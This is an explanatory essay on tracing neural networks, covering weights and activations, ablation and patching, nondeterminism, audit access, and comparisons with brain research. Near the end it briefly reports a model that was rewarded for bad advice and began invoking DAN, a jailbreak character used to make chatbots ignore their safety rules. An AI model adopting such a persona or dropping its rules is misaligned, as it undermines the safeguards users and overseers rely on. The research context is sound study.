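# Tracing what a neural network does, and whether it can be done for modern AI systems

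## Code, weights and activations, and what it means to trace them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions on long lists of numbers. Chatbots, image classifiers and speech recognisers now use these networks. Engineers write the code that fixes the order of the steps, but most of the numbers used in them are set by training. The computer starts with random values and adjusts them gradually, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the ones the engineers want. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and it stays fixed after training.

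To use the network, a computer takes an input and runs the arithmetic once from beginning to end. This run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the computer calculates along the way are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Anyone who has a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, change them and run the arithmetic again. Tracing means using that access to follow how an input becomes an output. Most of this work belongs to a field called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Whether tracing is feasible for a modern AI system depends a good deal on the goal, and the reason is easiest to see in a very small network.

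### A network traced by hand

An example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons, h1 and h2. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

With both inputs at 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output y is 2 − 2 = 0. A reader can work out each of the other three cases in a few seconds. The last column of the table gives the output after changing the −2 in the third line to −1.

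| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 | y = h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the −2, the network computes "exactly one of the two". The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 rises above zero only when both are on, and the −2 then cancels the count. With −1 instead, the network computes "at least one of the two".

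In both cases, the computer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces a negative sum with zero, then multiplies by weights and adds again. A network's code contains only these steps, so nobody could tell from the code alone which of the two functions it computes, because that depends on the weights. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) states the general rule that an architecture (the arrangement of the steps) and a set of weights together determine what a network does on every possible input.

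### Why this is unlike stepping through ordinary software

Programmers have long used debuggers to follow a computation. A debugger pauses a program at each line and shows the current value of every variable. To check whether exactly one of two binary inputs, a and b, is 1, a programmer might write "if a differs from b, return 1; otherwise return 0". Someone stepping through that program can see whether the condition was met and read the reason for the result from the line itself. In a payroll program, the variables have names like "overtime_hours", and a branch exists because a person decided that overtime should pay more.

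Stepping through the little network gives 2, then 1, then 0. Because h2 has no label in the network, the person doing the tracing had to work out that it was "the correction for both inputs being on", and could have got it wrong. A compiled program is a closer comparison, since compilers also strip out names and comments. But a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code, so there may be no tidy version to recover.

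The code of a language model, the sort of network behind a chatbot, can be nearly as uninformative as those three lines. In February 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete language model in a single 200-line Python file that includes the training procedure. He trained its 4,192 weights on about 32,000 first names, which took roughly a minute on a laptop, and it then produced new names such as "karia" and "vialan". Before training, the same code does little better than guess at random among 27 characters. If it is given a list of city names instead, it learns to produce city names, with no other change to the code.

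Karpathy's statement that the mechanism "is fully contained in the 200 lines above" is true of the operations. But what makes "karia" a likelier name than "kqxzz" is stored in the 4,192 weights, and the file contains only the procedure for producing them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) draws the same contrast for image recognition, between under 100 lines of code and millions of weights.

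### One token through a transformer

Karpathy's program is a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He says large models keep its overall layout, so it can be used to explain how they are organized. Suppose the model has received the letters e, m, m and has to score what might come next.

A token is the unit of text that a model handles. Commercial models use about 100,000 different tokens, which are whole words and pieces of words. *microgpt* has 27, the letters of the alphabet plus a marker for the start or end of a name. It numbers them from zero, so m is token 12.

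The number 12 means nothing by itself. The code uses it to look up a row of 16 weights in a table, looks up a second row for the token's position in the name, and adds the two rows together. These 16 numbers begin the residual stream, a running sum to which every later part of the network adds its result. (The code also rescales the 16 numbers to a standard size at this point, and again before each block.)

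Attention comes next, and it is the only place where information passes from one token to another. The code multiplies the 16 numbers by weights to produce three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. An attention head compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It converts the resulting scores into shares that sum to one and averages the values in those proportions. At the second m, the head can draw on four tokens: the start marker, the e, the first m and the second m itself. Karpathy gives the example of a head that has learned to pick out recent vowels. Such a head would give the e a large share and move information about it to the position of the second m. *microgpt* has four heads working in parallel, and the code adds their results into the residual stream.

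The next step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which here is a block of 64 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and sets negative totals to zero, as h1 and h2 do above. Another set of weights turns the 64 activations back into 16 numbers, which the code adds to the residual stream. One attention block and one MLP block together make a layer. *microgpt* has one layer, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. In large models, the residual stream at each token is a list of more than 10,000 numbers.

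Finally, the code multiplies the 16 numbers by 27 rows of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. That gives 27 logits, the scores for the possible next tokens. If training went well, "a" scores high after "emm". The code converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input and repeats the procedure.

For tracing, the most useful fact in all this is that the residual stream is a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the original lookup plus the outputs of all the earlier layers, and show that each attention head makes its own separate addition. In *microgpt* it follows that the logit for "a" after "emm" splits exactly into 69 parts: one from the lookup, four from the heads and 64 from the neurons. Anyone can print the 69 parts in order of size. (Large models usually rescale the stream once more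 before the logits, which makes the split a little less clean.)

The list doesn't show why a neuron that played a large part was active, since its activation also depends on the lookup and the heads. It also doesn't show what else that neuron responds to. In larger models many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The 16 numbers in the stream don't have fixed individual meanings either. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour with entirely different numbers.

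### How many steps there are

Nearly all the work in a forward pass is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. In Karpathy's *microgpt*, one short function does this with one multiplication and one addition per weight, which gives the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token. The function uses 3,504 of the model's 4,192 weights for each token; the others are in the lookup tables. That makes about 7,000 operations, plus up to a thousand more for comparing queries with keys and averaging the values. At one operation a second, a person could finish the arithmetic for one token in about two hours.

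A dense model uses every weight to process every token. One with 32 billion weights needs about 64 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would need about 2,000 years for one token and about a million years for a reply of 500 tokens. A computer takes a fraction of a second per token, so it can run the model and save the results. But nobody will ever read through every step for even one token, as a person could in an afternoon for *microgpt*.

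Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of new models, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them per token, and that Kimi K2.5 has a trillion and uses 32 billion.

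By the two-operations rule, Kimi K2.5 needs about as many operations per token as the dense model of 32 billion weights, though it is about thirty times larger. The Qwen model needs 34 billion operations per token, fewer than the 54 billion of its much smaller dense relative, Qwen3.6-27B. The lower count makes a single pass easier to record. It helps much less with explaining the model as a whole, because the router can pick different experts for the next token. An explanation of the whole Qwen model still has to account for all 397 billion weights and the router's choices.

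### Changing the network to see what matters

Reading activations shows researchers what was present during a run, but they have to interfere with the run to learn what affected the output.

Ablation removes a part, most simply by setting its activation to zero. With h2 removed, the hand-traced network's four outputs, in the order of the table, are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the output for both inputs on has changed, which supports the idea that h2 handles that case. The example also shows how an ablation can mislead, since a researcher who tested only the first three inputs would have concluded that h2 does nothing.

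Some researchers replace a part's activation with its average instead of zero, on the grounds that zero may itself be an unusual value. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25, and fixing it there changes every output, giving −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two procedures test slightly different things, so a report that a part "matters" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researcher used.

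Patching replaces an activation with the value it had in a different run. If we save h1 and h2 from a run on (1, 0) and put both into a run on (0, 1), the result doesn't change, because the saved values are the same as the ones they replace. So the two neurons record how many inputs were on, but not which. A trace of either run alone would not have shown this.

Next, suppose we copy h2 from a run on (1, 1), where it is 1, into a run on (1, 0). The output falls from 1 to −1, which confirms that h2 can lower the output by two. But the unpatched network never outputs −1 on any of its four inputs, and its h1 and h2 are never both 1. Patches often put a network into states it doesn't reach in normal use, which is a reason for some caution about what they prove.

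The same operations work on a transformer. To test whether a head in *microgpt* carries information about vowels, one could save the head's output at the second m of "emm", put it into a run on "omm", and see whether the scores move towards those for "emm". The procedure is the same in a large model, but there are far more places to try.

### Reading weights without running the network

With a network as small as h1 and h2, a person can skip all this and work out the function from the weights on paper. In late 2026 several groups tested whether language models could do the same for somewhat larger networks. Researchers at MIT had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of that year, could read and write the weights of small networks directly as text. According to the summary in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Astra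 named the game that a small network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Willison then found that a model running on his laptop could do one of the MIT group's weight-reading examples.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed part of this. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the game almost perfectly and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were using information in the weights. But most of that information came from the input layer, whose layout reflects the layout of the game's inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that, even without reading the weights, a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like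 one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) set a stricter test by training a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the output of a tiny one-layer transformer, given that transformer's weights and an input. The language model could learn a single step, multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. On the whole computation, its accuracy stalled at 45%, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten possible answers. The paper attributes the failure to chaining the steps together, since the model was given all the weights. An ordinary computer can run a transformer of that size almost instantly and without error, so running the network and recording what happens looks like a much more reliable way to trace it.

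### Four things that "tractable" can mean

Tracing a neural network can mean at least four different things, so people who call it tractable or hopeless may not be talking about the same one. The hand-traced network is small enough to show all four.

Recording a computation means saving the intermediate values of a run. For the input (1, 1), the record is 2, 1, 0. This is feasible for any network whose weights someone has, whatever its size, because it takes one forward pass and somewhere to store the numbers.

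Explaining one output means saying which of those values mattered and how. On (1, 1) the output is 0 because h2 became active and cancelled the 2 that h1 contributed. On (1, 0) h2 plays no part, so a correct explanation of that output can leave out half of the network.

An explanation of one behaviour over many inputs has to hold for a whole class of cases. "Exactly one of the two" is such an explanation, and checking it takes four runs. Language models have too many possible inputs for a complete check. Even *microgpt*, with its 4,192 weights, could receive more than 10²¹ different names of fifteen letters, so the researcher must either test a sample or argue from the structure of the network. Goworek and colleagues tested a sample for a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models had each rewritten the network as a Python program, and the programs chose the same action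 as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. That is strong evidence about those states and reasonable evidence about similar ones. The case was favourable because Astra had written the network's weights, and the researchers found that networks made in this way behave like compiled programs.

Explaining the whole network requires an account of everything it computes, on any input. "Exactly one of the two" is not such an account even for the hand-traced network, because it describes the output only when each input is 0 or 1, which covers four pairs of inputs. For the inputs 3 and 0, the output is −1, which doesn't answer whether exactly one input is on. The full account is that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It is 0 when the sum is zero or less, equals the sum from 0 to 1, and then falls by one for each further increase of one in the sum, without limit.

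This last goal is much harder to achieve for a transformer. When Elhage and colleagues attempted it in 2021, they studied only models with at most two layers, and they removed the MLP blocks because they had had much less success in understanding them.

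## What can be known about an artificial network and about a brain

All four kinds of tracing need the network's numbers, and neuroscientists almost never have the equivalent numbers for a brain. Much of the optimism about tracing rests on that difference. An artificial network can be fully specified, which means that someone holds an exact record of every part, connection and rule of operation, and can rerun and alter the network at will. For a language model, five things together fix the output:

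- the architecture;
- the weights;
- the input, meaning all the text the model receives, including earlier turns of a conversation and any instructions that the user doesn't see;
- the random seed, a starting number from which the computer generates its "random" draws, so that the same seed always gives the same draws;
- the numerical details, meaning how many digits the computer keeps for each number and in what order it adds them.

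Without a fixed seed, *microgpt* may continue "emm" with an "a" on one run and an "i" on the next. Numerical details can also affect the output. Language models commonly run on 16-bit numbers, and the usual format holds only two or three significant digits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested what chosen neurons contribute in four small language models, reports that two candidate answers often received exactly the same score. When scores are that close, a rounding difference can decide which answer the model gives.

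### What full specification permits

With those five things, a researcher can save every activation in a run and put any of them back later, using a few lines of code. For a brain, this is still a thought experiment. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagined recording the action potentials (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal) of every neuron in a person's brain during a conscious experience, then playing them back into the same neurons. They asked whether the experience would return.

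Being able to repeat a run exactly is just as useful. A neuroscientist who stimulates a cell and sees the animal turn left has to repeat the trial many times, because the animal might have turned left anyway. For a network that always gives the same output for a given input, two runs on that input are enough, one with a change to the network and one without. If the outputs differ, the change caused the difference.

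The researcher can also change any single value, and a computer can do so for every neuron in turn. Neuron Personas, an online library of such experiments, reports one that covered all 442,368 MLP neurons in a language model. The experimenters raised each neuron's activation, then lowered it, and each time asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Nobody could do this to an animal or a person and restore the brain to its earlier state after each trial.

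The sweep covers every neuron, but only one at a time and for one question. Pushing every pair of neurons, in every combination of up and down, would require about 442,000 times as many replies. If the original sweep took a day, testing the pairs would take about 1,200 years.

A reply of this kind shows that the neuron can tip the model into a persona when someone changes its activation, but not that the model uses the neuron for that purpose. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) made a relevant comparison in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They wanted to make a fictional chat character in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, more guarded. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, fed all 16 replies through the model, and looked for neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds. After trying out candidates,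 they chose neuron 7515 of layer 9.

They then raised that neuron's activation enough to change the residual stream by 30% of its typical size. Three other language models rated the character's replies for distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). One rater's average rose from 1.17 to 2.92. But when Chawla and Dhiman pushed three randomly chosen neurons in the same layer equally hard, that rater's averages also rose, to between 1.50 and 1.83. Pushing a random neuron therefore produced about a fifth to two-fifths of the effect. Some of the 34,220 personas may well have a similar origin.

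The chosen neuron also affected more than distance. When asked for 9 times 6, the character sometimes answered "Who cares about math". It gave the right answer in one of three trials with the push and in all three without it. Human judges compared pairs of replies without knowing which was which, and found the two replies about equally distant in many of the pairs.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses a gentler method called resampling, which patches in the neuron's value from another prompt, so the new value is one that occurs when the network runs normally. The researchers changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, whereas a surgeon cannot remove a brain cell for just one moment of a thought.

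### Identical prompts with different answers

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, so users might doubt that its output is fixed. Most of this variation comes from the seed. The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. Setting it to zero removes the variation from the seed, because the computer then always takes the token with the highest score, but some variation remains.

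In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test on a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

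The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the first two, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A forward pass contains billions of additions, so the order in which they are done can shift the scores slightly.

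Thinking Machines found that a language model's scores for the same prompt can vary slightly with the number of other people using the server. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Once this changes one token, the model is continuing a different text. The variation is often blamed on the graphics chip, whose many processors may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause in a language model's forward pass. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers repeatedly on a graphics chip gives the same result to the last digit.

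The researchers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

This case doesn't undermine the definition, because the users lacked one of the five things, the order of addition, which depended on other people's requests. A researcher running the model on one machine can hold that order fixed. Repeating the work on another machine may be harder, since a different chip or software version can round differently. Chawla and Dhiman also cite replications in which the effect of pushing a neuron varied with quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, though a quantized copy is strictly a different network.

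### Closed weights and agents

GPT-6 Astra is as fully specified as *microgpt*, but only for people inside OpenAI. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that safety auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and see outputs. They say auditors with only this access can miss failures that nobody thought to prompt for, and have little evidence to explain the failures they do find. The paper calls for white-box access, which also lets auditors see and change the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access, such as documentation and details of the training data.

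Companies can object that anyone with a copy of the weights could leak or misuse them. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work at a secure site, or through an interface that runs their analyses without giving them the weights. That seems technically sound, but the company would still decide who gets access unless a law required otherwise.

In 2026, public research on model internals relies largely on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing what researchers have found inside models, has material on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open models can be very large; Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights. But most outsiders can only prompt Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 and read the replies, which puts them in roughly the position of a psychologist with a human subject.

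Agents raise a different problem. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending messages to other agents. Its next step depends on the results and replies it gets. The model is still fully specified, but the websites and other companies' agents it interacts with are not.

A partial remedy is to log everything the agent receives and feed the log back in later. This reproduces the original run exactly, but it stops working when the researcher changes something inside the model. Suppose an agent looked up the 9:10 train, and the log contains the page it saw. If an ablation makes the agent choose the 10:40 instead, the log has no page for that train, and the live site may have changed its prices since. Chawla and Dhiman encountered a milder form of this problem in six-turn conversations. They sent the same messages to the altered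 and unaltered models, but each model's earlier replies stayed in its own conversation, so the inputs differed by the last turn. Researchers can avoid the problem by copying the agent's entire environment, which is practical for a folder of files but impossible for the internet.

### Recording and disturbing a living brain

An electrode placed near a neuron picks up its action potentials, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. Modern probes carry hundreds of contacts and record hundreds of neurons at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers a whole human brain without surgery, but it measures changes in blood oxygen over seconds. Each point in the image usually averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

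Recordings of brains are much less complete than recordings of artificial networks. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, the International Brain Laboratory (2025), a collaboration of neuroscience groups, pooled recordings of about 620,000 neurons from 139 mice. A single mouse has around 70 million neurons, so even the pooled total is less than 1% of the number in one brain. Small transparent animals are easier to record. In *Whole-brain functional imaging at cellular resolution using light-sheet microscopy*, Ahrens and colleagues (2013) imaged more than 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, but only about once every 1.3 seconds, and a neuron can fire many times in that interval.

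Keeping track of even one cell in a brain takes work, because an electrode can shift in the tissue overnight. In an artificial network, a neuron can always be found by its layer and number, such as neuron 7515 of layer 9. *Electrical fingerprints track single neurons over several months*, a report in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes a method called UnitMatch that recognises a cell by the shape of its signals. What a cell does depends on its type, connections and region, none of which a recording of its activity shows directly. *Know Thyself by Knowing Others* describes inferring these properties from activity as a significant challenge, and presents a neural network trained to help with it.

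Some of what shapes a brain's activity may lie outside its neurons. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 on experiments in which astrocytes, cells long thought to play only a supporting role, tuned the activity of neurons. In April it described a form of plasticity that rewires the brain after a single experience. If one experience can do that, a second trial on the same animal doesn't exactly repeat the first.

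Neuroscientists learn about causes mainly from lesions and stimulation. In the best-known lesion case, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known as H.M., in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet Brenda Milner found that he improved over several days at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Memory for events and memory for skills therefore depend on at least partly different tissue. But the surgeon had removed several structures together, and nobody could put them back one at a time to see which loss had caused the memory problem.

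Stimulation can be more precise. In optogenetics, researchers add a gene that makes chosen neurons respond to light, then switch those neurons on or off with a laser. This is the closest biological equivalent to setting an activation directly in an artificial network. It works best on cells that researchers can reach and mark genetically. A neuron driven by light may also fire in a pattern it never produces on its own, and the same concern applies to patching.

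### Wiring diagrams of a worm, a fly and part of a mouse

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. White, Southgate and colleagues published the first nearly complete one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and each has a name, since the same cells occur in nearly the same places in every worm. The worm is a natural test of whether such a map is enough to understand a nervous system, and researchers have had the map for four decades.

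In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the others, and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. In many pairs, one neuron affected the other without a direct connection between them. Using mutant worms, the researchers traced part of the difference to neuropeptides, chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding fluid and that can reach cells elsewhere. Some of these effects were fast, appearing in less than a second. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomy did.

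A connectome therefore contains much less information than a list of weights. A connectome of the hand-traced network would show that both inputs connect to h1 and h2, and that h1 and h2 connect to y. It wouldn't show whether the last weight was −2 or −1, which determines whether the network computes "exactly one of the two" or "at least one of the two". Anatomists can count the synapses (the points of contact) between two cells as a rough guide to the connection's strength, and can often guess from the chemistry whether it excites or inhibits. Neither method gives an exact weight, and a single number can't describe all the properties of a real synapse.

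Still, researchers can learn a lot from wiring when they know what a circuit is for. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (Dorkenwald and colleagues, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The same year Lappalainen and colleagues, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detection pathways. They didn't know the properties of the cells or the strengths of the synapses, so they kept the wiring fixed and trained those values until the model could detect motion in video. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

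That result is evidence against reading the worm study as proof that connectomes are useless. But the researchers needed more than the connectome. If they hadn't known that these cells detect motion, they would have had no task on which to train the missing values.

Wiring diagrams of brains have kept growing. Berg and colleagues (2025) mapped the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS consortium (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then reconstructed the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. That volume holds more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses. Because the consortium had both activity and wiring for the same cells, it could show that neurons with similar responses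 tend to connect to each other. However, a cubic millimetre is only about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and the activity comes from one animal on a limited number of occasions.

### What behaviour can show by itself

Psychologists usually have no data on the brain's wiring or signals, so they vary what a person sees or has to do, measure the response, and ask which internal process would produce that pattern. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the two drawings, by about a second for every 60 degrees. This suggests that people turned one of the objects in their minds at a steady rate, but the experiment doesn't show how neurons do this.

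With animals, the hard part is often ruling out a simpler explanation. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst studied Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans did well only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. He was watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Pfungst had to change the test conditions to discover how Hans got his correct answers.

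Both kinds of experiment can be adapted to language models. Response time is a poor measure, because a transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. But a researcher can ask a model the same question 1,000 times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, whereas a person gets tired, remembers the last question and starts guessing what the experiment is about.

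### The two subjects compared

The table assumes a researcher who has the network's weights. An outsider with only black-box access would have just the row on behaviour.

| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | All known, with exact strengths | Whole brains mapped in a few small animals; strengths mostly estimated |
| Activity | Every activation in every run | A small sample in mammals; most neurons, slowly, in some small animals |
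| Repetition | Exact, if the seed and numerical details are fixed | Approximate, since the animal changes between trials |
| Intervention | Any value, alone, and fully reversible | Some cells, often with side effects |
| Copies | As many as storage allows | None, though some worm and fly cells can be matched between individuals |
| Behavioural tests | Millions of trials, but the model may have read about the test | Fewer trials, limited by fatigue, learning and ethics |
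| Kinds of part | Neurons in a layer all follow the same rule | Cell types that differ in shape, genes and chemistry |
| Layout | A neuron's position within a layer means nothing | Position is informative, and most neurons connect to few others |
| Origin | Training, which the developer can record in full | Evolution and development, which related species help to reconstruct |

Biology has some advantages in the last three rows. Cell types save a great deal of work. FlyWire's researchers sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,000 types, many of which contain hundreds of near-identical cells. Lappalainen and colleagues could give all the cells of a type the same properties, which left about 700 unknown values in a model with tens of thousands of neurons. A language model's MLP neurons have no such labels, so researchers have to look for groupings themselves.

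Anatomy also narrows the possibilities. Long connections use space and energy, so a neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, whereas every neuron in an MLP block connects to the whole residual stream. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their method of predicting activity from wiring was more likely to succeed when connections were sparse, which suggests it would be less likely to work on an ordinary transformer.

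Evolution offers clues about purpose. An eye is for seeing, and a biologist can compare the eyes of related species to learn which parts matter. The comparison with a network is less one-sided here, because developers know exactly what they trained a model to do and can save its weights at every stage of training. But knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token gives very little idea of what neuron 7515 of layer 9 is for.

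### What each field has borrowed

At a workshop at New York University in March 2023, AI researchers talked about ablation and probing much as physiologists talk about lesions and electrodes. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay proposed merging AI research and neuroscience at the meeting. She thought neuroscience would gain the most. *Trading places*, also in The Transmitter, compares the ambition to trace artificial networks neuron by neuron to the biological field of connectomics. It quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues, who asked in 2020 what would emerge from "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections".

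Neuroscientists also experiment on artificial networks to learn about brains. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues wanted to know why human brains have areas that respond mostly to faces. As The Transmitter recounts, they trained a network of more than 100 million weights to recognise 450 kinds of object and name 1,700 celebrities, then disabled parts of it. Some units mattered for faces and others for objects, a division that nobody had built into the network and that appeared only in the later layers. The team concluded that brains must acquire their face areas from experience. But the experiment shows only that learning can produce such a division, and a brain could still be born with one. To the team's surprise, a network they trained on food also developed units specialised for food, and other groups have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain. The food result supports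 the approach better than the face result does, because it came before the discovery in the brain.

Lindsay's group used a network to test the old idea of a "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires only at the sight of one particular person. They found neurons that responded only to certain objects, but tracing the flow of information showed that these neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. If the same can happen in a brain, the recordings of selective cells that neuroscientists have long relied on are weak evidence about what those cells are for.

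Neuroscientists have also adopted machine learning's practice of ranking models by how well they predict. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to a network, use some of the images to work out how to predict the monkeys' neural responses from the network's activations, and test the predictions on the rest. Brain-Score, a website set up in 2018, ranks more than 200 vision models partly in this way, and now also covers language models. In 2021 Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicted the brain activity of people reading and listening to sentences especially well.

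Good prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism, though. *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can also cause headaches. A program might use patients' headaches to predict who will improve, but curing the headaches wouldn't affect the improvement. It also describes how interventions can mislead, because altering part of a network can change a behaviour in the expected way even when that part doesn't normally produce it. Machine-learning researchers demonstrated this on artificial networks, where they could check, but neuroscientists also infer what parts of the brain do from the effects of lesions and stimulation in animals. A test of neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor had already raised similar doubts.

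Researchers have also tested models with experiments from psychology. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model a set of standard tests of human reasoning and decision-making. It matched or outperformed people on many written problems, but small changes to the wording could cause serious errors. A likely reason is that the original problems, or discussions of them, were in its training text. Later models are far more capable, but researchers still need to change existing experiments, especially famous ones, before giving them to a model.

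Some controls are possible with a model but not with a patient, because a model can be copied as it was before a change. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) considers models that training has changed in a way that resembles a human disorder. It proposes comparing such a model with a "told copy", a copy from before the training that only reads the relevant material. If the told copy changes in the same way, a description alone can produce the result. Otherwise, the training had an effect that the descriptions didn't.

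Even then, training might only have strengthened a character that the model had learned from text. The paper cites a model that researchers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. It began to mention DAN more often in its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer. DAN is a character that users invented to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. To test this explanation, the paper suggests intervening on the character itself in a case where the two explanations predict different results.

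## Whether complete access amounts to understanding

A researcher who holds a model's weights has most of what neuroscientists would like to have for a brain. That suggests an argument that such a model can't really be mysterious:

1. The network is fully specified.
2. The specification determines every output.
3. Therefore, anyone who follows the specification from input to output has explained the output.

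The first two statements are true if the researcher also has the seed and the numerical details. The third follows from them only if we also assume that a complete record of what produced an output explains it. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), grants that neural networks are completely transparent in the sense that nothing in them is hidden. People who still feel that something is missing must want more than access.

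### What an explanation adds to a record

Suppose we give the hand-traced network twenty inputs instead of two and change nothing else. The neuron h1 adds up all twenty, h2 subtracts 1 from the same total, and the output is still h1 − 2·h2. There are 1,048,576 ways to set the inputs to 0 or 1. A computer could run them all and save every intermediate value in a complete, error-free record. A person reading that record would still have to notice that the output is above zero only when exactly one input is on.

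That sentence is much shorter than a million lines of results. Compression matters because people can hold only so much in mind, and Lillicrap and Kording consider a compact description necessary for any meaningful understanding.

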